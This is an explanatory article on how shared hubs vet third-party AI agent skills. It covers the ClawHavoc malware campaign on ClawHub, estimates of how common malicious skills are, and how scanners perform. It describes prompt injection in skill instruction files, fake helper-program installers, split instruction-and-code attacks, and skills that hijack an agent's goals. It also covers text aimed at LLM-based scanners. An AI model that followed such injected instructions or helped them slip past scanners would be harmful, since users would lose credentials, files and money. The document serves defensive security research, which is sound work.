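# Vetting third-party LLM agents in shared agent hubs

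## Agent hubs and the checks a submission can face

An agent hub is a shared site, similar to an app store, where people publish AI agents or add-ons for them and others find and install them. Users therefore run strangers' work next to their own files, accounts and passwords. Vetting means checking a submission (an agent or add-on offered to a hub) both before and after the hub lists it. Hubs differ a great deal in how much vetting they do, and some appear to do none.

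### Agents, skills and tool servers

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions to complete a task. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model replies with an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text the model reads, and lets the model choose again until the task is done. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026, has only four core tools, according to *SoK* (2026): read, write, edit and a command shell. The shell alone lets the agent do nearly anything the user could do at the keyboard.

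A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. A tool server is a program that offers functions for an agent to call, such as searching a calendar. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside tools. When an agent calls a tool server, the publisher's code does the work, whereas a skill tells the agent how to do the work itself with tools it already has. A crawl in July 2026 for *@skills* (2026) found official skill collections from AWS, Google, Elastic and others. The paper's explanation is that a company can reach every agent that has a shell by shipping one command-line program and one skill.

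Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill then operates inside the agent's existing session, with whatever shell, files, network connection and credentials the agent already has. Installation is risky because it lets a stranger's text direct the agent's use of these privileges, even though it adds no new ones. If the agent can read its user's email, for example, the skill in effect can too.

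Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two hubs, ClawHub and SkillsMP, in July and August 2026. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, and 13% that they could reach credentials. A language model inferred these figures from the files, and the sample left out both the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the figures do not represent either hub as a whole. Wide access also does not imply bad intent, and only 5.4% of the listings received a suspicious or malicious verdict.

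### What a submission contains

A small skill for summarising spreadsheets, similar to one that Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, use as their illustration, might consist of two files. The first is the instruction file, which always has the name SKILL.md:

```
---
name: csv-summary
description: Summarise a CSV file when the user wants an overview.
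allowed-tools: Read Bash(python3:*)
---
1. Ask which file to summarise, unless the user has named one.
2. Run: python3 scripts/summarise.py <file>
3. Describe the columns, the missing values and any odd entries.
```

The second is the script that step 2 runs:

```
import sys, pandas
print(pandas.read_csv(sys.argv[1]).describe(include="all"))
```

The agent normally sees only the name and description until a task seems to match them. It then loads the numbered steps and follows them. A reviewer therefore has two things to read, the code and the prose, and either can do harm. Text placed where an agent will read it, in order to make the agent do something its user did not ask for, is a prompt injection, and a skill can carry one without containing any code at all. (Attackers had already put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub when researchers uncovered the campaign in February 2026.)

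In at least one major agent, according to Pandey and colleagues, the `allowed-tools` line removes the confirmation prompts for the tools it lists and leaves every other tool available. Here it would let the agent start any Python program without asking. The line is easy to misread as a limit on which tools the skill can use. It also cannot express access to credentials, and nothing compares it with what the files do. Of 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 declared anything, and 59% of those understated what their files could do, so a hub that relied on declarations would learn very little about most of its catalogue.

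The script also imports pandas, a widely used data library that is not in the folder. The hub stores the two files, but the user's machine also runs whichever version of pandas is installed there. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 listings that declared an outside dependency, and all but 41 had at least one with no fixed version.

### From upload to installation

ClawHub is the public hub for OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation, anyone with a GitHub account old enough to pass a check can upload a skill. The author runs one command, `clawhub skill publish ./csv-summary --version 1.0.0`, and the hub stores the folder under that version number and runs automated checks on it. A release that the checks hold or block may disappear from the public catalogue, though its owner can still see it in a dashboard. Otherwise, the skill has a public page with its files, version history,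 downloads, stars and a summary of the latest scan. Users can read this page before running an install command, which copies the folder into the agent's workspace. Signed-in users can report a skill, and moderators can hide it or ban the account that published it.

The scan summary often gives a qualified judgment rather than a pass or a fail. The overview on ClawHub's page for *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, itself a security tool, describes the skill as "a coherent security-scanning helper, with cautions" and advises users to install the accompanying program in an isolated environment where possible.

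Other users provide little help in judging a listing. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 78% of ClawHub's listings in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment. Of those whose text they could read, 84% matched at least one pattern for privileged actions, such as running commands or using the network. A match is weak evidence of danger, since a web address is enough to count as network access, but the findings suggest that few people are closely checking material that deserves scrutiny.

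Some hubs have no upload step. The directory skills.sh, which the web company Vercel runs, indexes public skills that people install with Vercel's command-line tool and ranks them by number of installs. At launch, one command could install a skill into 17 agents, according to Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem*. Partner firms audit each skill, and Vercel's *About skills.sh* states that the directory excludes skills that fail every partner's audit. Under that rule, a skill that passes only one audit stays listed, with the results on its page. SkillsMP uses a scraper to collect skills from GitHub. In 2025 it required at least two stars and scanned for "basic quality indicators", and its *Claude Skills Marketplace* page told users to review the code themselves before installing.

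An index of this kind may link to skills without storing their files. *Context Matters* (2026) tried to collect the 79,735 skills listed on skills.sh and could retrieve 55,366 directly. Across the marketplaces it covered, 21,800 listed skills had disappeared from the repositories they pointed to. When an index only links to a skill, the author can also change the skill at its source without submitting anything to the hub.

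### Whole agents and remote services

Public hubs mostly host skills, but they can also host complete agents. Cerebrum, a toolkit for building agents that came out of Rutgers University in March 2025, includes a Community Agent Hub for this purpose. Authors upload a packaged agent with its dependencies, and the hub identifies each agent by author, name and version. Users can download an agent and run it, or talk to it through a chat page while it runs on a remote server. The download includes an integrity check, which can show that a file arrived unaltered but not whether the agent is safe.

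A third kind of listing contains no program, only a description of a service that runs on the publisher's machines. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry with entries like this. Each has a manifest, a machine-readable file stating what the submission does, what access it needs and who published it. In the paper's example, the manifest for an agent that reviews proposed code changes lists the inputs it expects, constraints such as making no direct writes to the main copy of the code, and the web addresses where other programs can reach it. The registry checks that the manifest has the right form. A hub that lists such a service can send it test requests but cannot read its code, which the publisher can change at any time without a new submission. The risk to the user also changes, because the service does not run on their computer but does receive whatever data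 their agent sends it.

Large registries increasingly handle agents, tool servers and skills together. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation defines all three as sibling entries in one registry, and Agentic Community's *Security scanner* documentation describes an open-source registry with a separate scanner for each.

### The checks, and which hubs run them

Rama, Mei and Zhang (2025) acknowledged in *Cerebrum (AIOS SDK)* that their hub had no formal vetting process for uploaded agents. They named security scanning, performance validation and compliance checking as possible future work, and these three categories are a good starting point for classifying the checks a submission can face.

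For the spreadsheet skill, security scanning would mean searching its two files for anything that might steal or damage data. Performance validation would mean testing whether an agent summarises spreadsheets better with the skill than without it. Compliance checking would mean checking whether the listing breaks the hub's own rules or the law, for instance on personal data. A hub can also run the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can watch what happens without endangering real systems. It then has to decide what to do with the findings, and to keep checking as new versions arrive.

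Public hubs have adopted security scanning more widely than any other check. A scanner inspects a submission's files without running them and reports findings or a verdict. The table lists the scanners that Yang and colleagues recorded for five hubs in autumn 2026. The hub sizes come from several counts, including the count of skills.rest in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026).

| Hub | Size | Scanners, autumn 2026 |
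|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 68,096 listings on 14 July 2026 (Xiong and Zhang); 85,130 skills in a later crawl (Yang and colleagues) | ClawHub's own rule-based engine; SkillSpector (NVIDIA); AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) |
| skills.sh | 79,735 listed skills, March 2026 (*Context Matters*) | Agent Trust Hub (Gen Digital); Agent Scan (Snyk); Socket |
| skillmd.com | Unknown | SkillMD Review (its own); skill-scanner (Cisco); SkillSpector (NVIDIA) |
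| SkillsMP | Over 4 million skill files, September 2026 (Yang and colleagues) | None found; sources conflict |
| skills.rest | 20,048 skills without duplicates, December 2025 (*Agent Skills in the Wild*) | None found |

Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP, while Pandey and colleagues say its documentation describes automated scanning at install time, which they did not test. The hub sizes are only roughly comparable, since a count of files is not a count of distinct skills, and all of them go out of date quickly. A crawl of skills.sh for *Agent Skills* (2026) found 40,285 skills on 5 February 2026, about half the number in the table. ClawHub's scanners have changed too. In June 2026, Xiong and Zhang recorded an LLM-based scanner, a rule-based one and VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines.

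Because the public hubs mostly list skills, most of the evidence on vetting is about skills. A whole agent has its own control program, and often its own tools and choice of model, so a scanner that does well on skills may do worse on agents.

### Four measures of a check

Suppose a hub receives 100 submissions, of which 10 are malicious, and a scanner flags 17 of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
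|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of malicious submissions that the check catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless submissions that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged submissions that are malicious, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The hub's users care most about recall, while honest authors care about the false positive rate. Precision matters to whoever reviews the flagged submissions, more than half of which are harmless in this case.

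F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) ≈ 0.59

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a scanner cannot score well by being good at only one. If 10 of 100 submissions were malicious, a scanner that flagged all 100 would have perfect recall, 10% precision and an F1 of 0.18. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's own rule-based engine had perfect precision because it blocked none of 591 harmless skills, but it caught only 66 of 886 malicious ones, for an F1 of 0.14.

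Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of all submissions that are malicious. If the same imaginary scanner checks 1,000 submissions and 10 are malicious, it still catches 8 but also flags 99 harmless ones. Recall and the false positive rate are unchanged, but precision falls to 7% and F1 to 0.14. In the collection that Yang and colleagues used, 60% of the skills were malicious, far more than any hub is likely to receive, so precision and F1 from such tests overstate how well a scanner would perform on a hub. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better to real hubs.

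All four numbers also depend on who decided which submissions were malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 real skills that an earlier dataset had labelled malicious and confirmed only 95. They excluded from their tests any skill that was risky without ill intent or whose intent they could not determine. Xiong and Zhang used a broader criterion, asking two reviewers to flag anything that warranted a closer look by a person. By that criterion, the three scanners that ClawHub was running in June 2026 had recall ranging from 22% to 61%, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from Yang and colleagues.

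## What can go wrong with an uploaded agent

An uploaded agent may deliberately steal from its users, accidentally expose them to danger, do its job badly or break a rule. The hub needs to know which kind of problem it has found because the right response differs. It might ban an author who uploads an agent built to steal, but send a bug report to one who made an honest mistake.

### Intent and harm

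Yang and colleagues sort skills by what the author intended and by whether the skill's behaviour could do damage. The two questions give four classes:

| Author's intent | Behaviour could do harm | No harmful behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Unclear | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

A skill that tries to steal passwords and fails because of a bug is still malicious. Harm matters only for skills with legitimate intent, which are risky if harmful and benign otherwise.

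The spreadsheet skill described earlier is benign. It would be malicious if a final step told the agent to upload the user's file to a stranger's server for "validation", an example from Yang and colleagues. It would be suspicious if it contained an unexplained block of scrambled code. It would be risky if it wrote the user's database password into a log file while fetching data, because someone else might read the log even though the author meant well.

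Mistakes that expose credentials are common. The Hacker News reports that the security company Snyk analysed 3,984 skills on ClawHub and found that 283 (7.1%) had critical flaws that exposed credentials in plain text. The credentials ended up in the text that the model reads and in output logs. However, a reviewer can't tell from a leak alone whether it was accidental or deliberate. Chen and colleagues, as cited by Yang and colleagues, found ten patterns of credential leakage across 520 skills and traced them to both careless developers and deliberate attacks.

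A mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does is a good reason to look closer, but it does not prove malice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, identified 157 malicious skills in two hubs and found that 115 of them had capabilities that a reader could not infer from the public description. They argue that honest developers have no reason to hide what their software does. But honest developers sometimes describe their software badly. Yang and colleagues examined mismatch warnings that scanners had wrongly counted against harmless skills and found a real mismatch in 43% of them, such as an exaggerated claim or an overly broad permission.

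Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, argue that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent works fit together. A skill that deletes cloud servers could be legitimate if its description discloses this and an administrator installs it for that purpose, but the same behaviour in a calendar skill would be alarming. Tools for testing a computer system's defences are especially hard to classify because they are offensive by design but may pose no threat to the person who installs them.

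### Harm without an attack

A submission can also cause harm without any attack, most simply by failing at its job. A spreadsheet skill might misread dates or ignore half the rows, and the user might then base a decision on the wrong summary. Yang and colleagues treat exaggerated functionality and poor documentation as problems distinct from malice, so a security check that works as intended would let such a skill through.

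A submission can also break a platform's rules or the law. Shen and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, studied 755,297 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure and share through OpenAI's GPT Store. They identified 2,051, or about 0.3%, that violated policies, for example by leaking private information or generating harmful content. Custom GPTs are closer to whole agents than skills are, but they run on OpenAI's servers and lack a skill's access to the user's computer, so the figure is weak evidence of how often shared agents endanger the user's machine.

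The line between breaking a rule and attacking a user is not always clear. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one scanner flagged a trading skill because it gave no risk warnings and did not ask for confirmation before live trades. The researchers counted the skill as harmless for security purposes, although a hub might well want a rule against such skills. Another skill in their test set told the agent to bias its company valuations. A scanner dismissed this as a compliance matter, but the researchers counted it as malicious. A user of that skill might lose money without losing any files or passwords.

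### Harmful code and harmful instructions

A skill can do harm through its code or its prose, which Yang and colleagues call the code channel and the instruction channel. A malicious script does the damage itself when it runs, much like conventional malware, while malicious text gets the agent to do the damage.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 kinds of malicious behaviour. Nine of them, including stealing credentials, installing malware and encrypting files for ransom, can work through either channel. The other six work only through instructions because they target the agent's reasoning. These include giving the agent a new role, telling it to ignore safety rules, secretly redirecting its task and slanting its answers.

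The third possibility is a mixed attack, which is split between the instructions and the code. The instructions tell the agent to prepare something, such as a settings file, and a script later uses it to complete the harmful action. Each part can look harmless alone, since writing and reading settings files are both normal, so a reviewer has to follow what passes from the instructions to the script. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that a harmless-looking skill can also direct the agent to a second, openly malicious one, which the paper's detector may miss because it examines one skill at a time.

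Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful features in their 157 skills. Of these features, 84% were in the instruction file and only 8.5% were in scripts or other code files. However, only a third of the features were attacks on the agent's instruction-following. Many of the rest were commands in the instruction file, such as one to download and run a program. A reviewer would therefore miss most of the harmful features by reading only the scripts, or by checking the instruction file only for manipulative language.

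The two styles of attack rarely appear together. Of the 157 skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 tried to override the instructions without downloading and running outside code, and only eight did both.

The boundary between the channels is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Many malicious skills claim to need a helper program and give directions for installing it, but the program is malware. The directions are prose, but the damage comes from code, and the user may be the one who follows them, not the agent. Guo and colleagues present one such skill as an example of prompt injection, yet they also report that prompt injection is nearly absent from a collection in which most skills use this trick. Statistics on how often attackers use each channel therefore depend heavily on how researchers classify these skills.

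### Files, connected tools and the running agent

Koc and colleagues separate three layers at which a skill can be risky. The first is its files, which may contain hidden instructions, dangerous commands, exposed passwords or directions to install software from an untrusted source. A hub that stores a skill can inspect all of its files before listing it.

The second layer is the tools and services that the skill connects the agent to, which determine what outside systems the agent can reach and what data can flow to them. An MCP server, for example, describes its functions to the agent in ordinary language. The agent may treat that description as an instruction, so a malicious server can mislead an agent even if all its skills are harmless. A skill can also connect the agent to a harmful service. Etteib and colleagues found a stock-analysis skill that sent every request through a server under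 the attacker's control. The attacker could see the requests and change the replies without running a command or reading a file on the user's machine.

The third layer is the running agent. The same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the user's request and whatever the agent reads while working. Koc and colleagues cite evidence that a model whose written answers are safe may still take unsafe actions when it has tools, so reading the skill, or even asking a model about it, cannot fully predict what the agent will do. The three ClawHub scanners they studied inspect the first two layers, but none fully observes the third.

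Koc and colleagues defined these layers for skills, but they also help with the other kinds of submission. A whole agent probably has more of its risk in the third layer than a skill does, because the agent brings its own control program. With a remote service, the hub cannot see the first layer.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-documented attack on an agent hub is ClawHavoc, which hit ClawHub in early 2026. At the time, ClawHub required only that publishers' GitHub accounts be a week old, and it did almost no security review. *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, gives a day-by-day account.

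The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, and three more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. Many posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading, finance or social media, and some had names that were slight misspellings of ClawHub's. Most came with professional-looking documentation with instructions to first install a helper program, which was malware that could steal passwords, browser data, private files and cryptocurrency wallets.

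The security company Koi disclosed the attack on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub that found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a human researcher validated every finding. Koi also released Clawdex, a tool that checks skills against its list of known malicious ones.

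By 3 February, a security advisory on GitHub stated that OpenClaw's community had removed the skills by hand. But two days later, Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages from one account still available, with a total of 14,285 downloads. The downloads show that the skills were reaching people, but not how many of them installed the fake helper program.

OpenClaw's founder responded by adding a reporting feature to the hub, which automatically hid a skill once three different users had reported it. Antiy CERT called this necessary but far from sufficient. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every published skill. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the skills in this campaign often had files that looked clean but told the agent to fetch and run malware from elsewhere. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledged that scanning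 was "not a silver bullet" and that a well-hidden prompt injection could still get through.

Reports of ClawHavoc give three different totals, which are easy to mistake for a steadily rising count. In order of date, they are:

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | About 1 February 2026 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 that Koi audited |
| 1,184 | 5 February 2026 | Malicious packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub, from 12 accounts, according to Antiy CERT |
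| 824 | 16 February 2026 | Malicious skills that Koi had found by the time the hub had grown past 10,700 skills |

The largest count, though not the latest, is from Antiy CERT, which searched the hub's history, including packages that moderators had already removed. Koi reported what its own scans found as the hub grew.

The totals also include more than one campaign. Koi assigned six of its original 341 skills to other attackers or techniques, and at least two of the early uploads in Antiy CERT's timeline are among those six. Only the first total, 341, gives a reliable share of the hub, at 12%. The 824 skills are about 8% of 10,700, but some may no longer have been listed when the hub reached that size. Dividing 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up would be meaningless, because most of the 1,184 had been removed by then.

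### How common malicious skills are

Several other studies have estimated the share of skills that are malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a technical report from Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand. *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 skills and identified 49 as likely malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills from seven registries, where its detector flagged 620 and a manual review confirmed 400. The table compares these with the studies above.

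| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | 341 | 12% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 on ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 (likely) | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | 206 (automated verdict) | 0.31% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
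| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 in LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh | 131 | 0.10% |

The small audits of ClawHub found that 2% to 12% of skills were malicious, while the larger scans found 0.1% to 0.3%. Timing explains part of the gap, since Koi counted during a mass upload, when the hub was still small. A few accounts can sharply raise a small hub's rate in a day, and the rate falls again as moderators delete the malicious skills and honest authors upload their own. The lower estimates are probably the better guide for a large hub in ordinary times.

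All of these figures depend on how much the researchers checked. Snyk counted each copy of a skill separately, which raised its total, but its researchers did not have time to review every skill their scanner flagged, which lowered it. The 206 on ClawHub are the hub's own automated verdicts, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as established fact or as an estimate of prevalence. The same system rated 25,504 skills, or 38% of the total, as suspicious, so ClawHub can look almost clean or heavily contaminated depending on which label a reader counts.

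Liu and colleagues searched all 98,380 skills in their collection for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a sandbox containing fake credentials, and 762 did something that warranted a closer look. Two researchers reviewed these separately and confirmed 157 as malicious. The hubs later removed all 157, which the team took as independent support for its labels.

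This method misses some attacks. The researchers did not examine the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each sandbox run lasted at most 60 seconds. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for all 4,130, they missed about 80 malicious skills, which would raise the rate from 0.16% to 0.24%. Another 93% of the reviewed candidates contained triggers that had not activated during the run. Liu and colleagues do not establish how many of these triggers would have done harm, so the true rate could be higher.

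A stricter definition lowers the estimate to about 0.1%. Yang and colleagues confirmed only 95 of these 157 skills as malicious, and judged 34 of the others benign and 28 risky or suspicious. The hubs removed all 157, but this does not settle the disagreement, because a hub has good reason to delete a skill that security researchers report, whether or not its author meant harm.

The scan by Etteib and colleagues shows how much of the uncertainty remains even after people have looked. Their detector flagged 359 skills, and two reviewers sorted them:

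| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious, in disguise | 82 |
| Openly malicious | 49 |
| Security-testing or other offensive tool | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 121 |

The reviewers could not settle a third of the cases. If all 121 were malicious, the rate would rise from 0.10% to 0.19%. Many of the openly malicious skills had words such as "stealer" in the title and may have been tests. The 82 disguised skills pose the clearest danger to ordinary users, who could install them by mistake. The total of 131 malicious skills is probably an undercount, because the detector's strict threshold caught only about half of the planted attacks in a laboratory test and the study did not focus on attacks in code.

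The rate also varied by hub. The same detector and reviewers found 48 malicious skills among 30,228 on ClawHub (0.16%), 83 among 102,194 on LobeHub (0.08%) and none among 2,512 on skills.sh. Finding none on skills.sh is only weak evidence that it is safer, because at LobeHub's rate a sample of that size would contain only about two.

Much higher figures usually measure something other than malicious skills. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found potentially risky patterns in 26% of skills and a scan by Cisco's tool that rated 11% as critical. Neither checked whether the skills' developers meant harm. Snyk's figure of 7.1% covers leaked credentials, so adding it to an estimate of malicious skills would combine accidents with attacks.

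### The known samples come from a few campaigns

Guo and colleagues gathered 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, but most of them resembled one another. 609 of them (86.6%) delivered malware, and nearly all of these used the fake helper program. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703 (81%), and about a third of the collection targeted cryptocurrency.

Many were also copies. Yang and colleagues compared the files and removed duplicates, which left 193 skills. They confirmed 148 of these as malicious, judged 19 benign and classed the other 26 as risky or suspicious. The smaller collection from Liu and colleagues has the same weakness, since a single actor made 85 of its 157 skills, each posing as a different brand.

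Samples of malicious skills are probably narrower than the real threat because of how researchers find them. Guo and colleagues started from published reports, then looked for other skills by the same accounts and on similar topics. This method efficiently collects the rest of a known campaign, but it is much less likely to find a lone attacker whom nobody has reported. Scans of whole hubs avoid this problem, but they can find only what their detectors recognise.

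Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions instead of the user's computer. One rewrote the agent's prompt to make it serve the skill author's project and spread that project to other agents. Because there are so few examples, a scanner that recognises fake installers can do well on the real samples while missing nearly all attacks of this kind.

Guo and colleagues tried to fill the gap by generating 3,214 more malicious skills, covering all 15 behaviours and both channels, as well as mixed attacks. They kept only those whose harmful behaviour they could confirm in a sandbox. These skills test scanners more broadly than the real samples do, but the researchers chose the mix of attacks, so a scanner's average score on them does not predict what share of malicious uploads to a hub it would catch.

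## Scanning the package for malicious code and injected instructions

Hubs can scan a submission in four ways: looking files up in records of known malware, matching them against fixed rules, having a language model read them once, or having an agent work through the whole package. These methods cost between almost nothing and about half a dollar per skill, and many products combine two or more. The test results below all come from skills and may not apply to whole agents.

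### Known-malware lookup

The method that takes the fewest resources is to check whether anyone has already identified a file as malware. The antivirus service VirusTotal is the best-known example. It very rarely flags an honest author's work. When Guo and colleagues ran it on 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub, it flagged four.

However, a lookup can detect harmful programs but not the purpose of a new skill. Among the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware, but only 16.7% of those that stole data and 9.1% of those that stole credentials. The malicious version of the spreadsheet skill, which tells the agent to upload the user's file for "validation", would probably pass because it is just an ordinary script with one malicious instruction.

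Scanners can also look up what a skill refers to. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, checks download addresses and file fingerprints against the company's threat database. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks up a skill's dependencies in a database of known vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues found that its queries often dropped or simplified the version numbers, so it flagged harmless skills for flaws that did not apply to them.

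### Fixed rules

A rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Some scanners add rules for combinations, such as reading a password and then contacting the network, or trace where data goes through a script's steps. Rules are fast and produce the same result every time for the same files. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's own engine took 0.05 seconds per skill, and two other rule-based scanners took four seconds or less.

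The hard part is deciding how much evidence should block a skill. ClawHub's engine sorts skills into clean, suspicious and malicious. Yang and colleagues counted only a malicious verdict as a block, and by that measure the engine caught 7.4% of malicious skills. A community-made scanner called skillscan-security, which adds up points for its matches, caught 85.1% but also blocked half of the harmless skills, so a hub could not rely on either scanner alone.

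Rules are especially poor at detecting attacks written in ordinary language. The attacks in OASB, one of the test collections, are in prose instead of code. Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5% of OASB's malicious skills with rules alone and 96.8% with the help of a language model.

Rules can also wrongly flag harmless settings. One of skill-scanner's rules looks for the exact name of a tool, so it does not recognise the entry `Bash(python3:*)` in the spreadsheet skill's header and reports the shell access as undeclared.

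### One reading by a language model

A language model can consider what a skill is for. In the simplest arrangement, the scanner puts the skill's text into one prompt and asks for a verdict. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four chat models. The prompt defined malicious behaviour, distinguished it from authorised development and security work, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict with a probability. It included only the skill's main instruction file, so the models could not catch an attack entirely in a separate script. The table gives the results on 1,500 malicious and 447 harmless skills.

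| Reader | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight labelled examples | 87.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 28.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 2.5% |

The models other than Grok raised few false alarms, but without examples they missed more than a quarter of the malicious skills. Eight examples helped GPT-5.5 a good deal, but extra reasoning did not help. GPT-5.5 and Grok cost $4.30 to $8.80 per 1,000 skills, and the two smaller models cost about $1.

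A hub can instead train a small model on labelled skills. Huang and colleagues built one, also called SkillScreen, which caught 95.6% of malicious skills with a false positive rate of 3.3%, even though the test attacks came from families absent from its training data. It scored 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on part of one graphics processor. A hub can also set a more precise cut-off for SkillScreen than for the chat models, whose probabilities took too few distinct values. To catch 99% of the malicious skills, SkillScreen had to flag 23% of the harmless ones, while the chat models had to flag at least 87%.

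Trained models wrongly flag many more harmless skills when those skills come from sources absent from the training data. Huang and colleagues tested SkillScreen on skills from MaliciousSkillBench, a collection of 9,740 skills that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, assembled from 11 public sources. When Huang and colleagues held back three whole sources for testing, SkillScreen's false positive rate rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in a simpler model that looks only at which words a skill contains. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources, and 62.4% when they did not, though it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the new sources.

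One held-back source contains skills generated from a template, so the harmless and malicious versions differ only in their commands. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless versions, whereas GPT-5.5 flagged none. SkillScreen had apparently learned what a suspicious collection looks like, while GPT-5.5 based its verdicts on the commands. A hub that trains its own scanner therefore needs harmless examples from many kinds of author, and Huang and colleagues found this a bigger obstacle than new kinds of attack.

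### An agent that reads the whole package

An agent can read one file and follow its references to others. A scanner called skill-vetter works this way and is itself a skill, available on ClawHub. It has a coding agent check where another skill comes from, read every file for warning signs such as scrambled code, judge whether the permissions fit the stated purpose, and write a report with a verdict. In their tests, Yang and colleagues let the agent read and search files but not run code or go online.

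AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner built by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, checks a skill in three stages. It first collects information about the skill, then compares the skill's description with its code and lists possible problems, and finally reviews that list to remove false alarms. It also searches for risky patterns, but the matches serve only as clues for the scanning agent. The scanner mainly checks whether the skill does what it claims to do. For example, reading a password file may be normal for a tool that manages settings, but not for one that summarises spreadsheets.

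Scanners that use a language model have a weakness that fixed rules lack, because a malicious skill may contain text addressed to the model. AI-Infra-Guard prompts its model to treat file contents as untrusted data and never as instructions. The program around the model also restricts the model to the skill's folder and does not let text from a file add tasks or end the scan. These measures limit what a misled model can do, but the text could still influence its verdict.

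AI-Infra-Guard has a second mode for live tool servers, whose code a hub may be unable to read. In this mode, the agent sees only each function's name, description and expected inputs. It checks the descriptions for manipulation, calls the functions with test inputs and looks for signs of trouble in the replies.

Agents that scan packages read far more text than a single prompt contains. In tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-scanner used 8,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per skill, while AI-Infra-Guard used 170,000 to 306,000.

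### How a scanner merges its findings

A scanner that combines rules with a language model needs a policy for cases where the two disagree. Cisco's skill-scanner puts all findings in one list and, where two overlap, keeps the higher severity. The model can add a finding or raise its severity, but it cannot remove one. SkillSpector instead sends every finding, whether from a rule or a model, to a second model pass, which rereads the files and keeps only the findings it confirms with at least 60% confidence.

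Suppose a rule flags a weather skill for sending its password to the weather service. If the rule rates this as severe, skill-scanner blocks the skill even if the model classifies the request as an ordinary login. SkillSpector can drop the finding, but it can also mistakenly drop the finding when the skill really is stealing the password.

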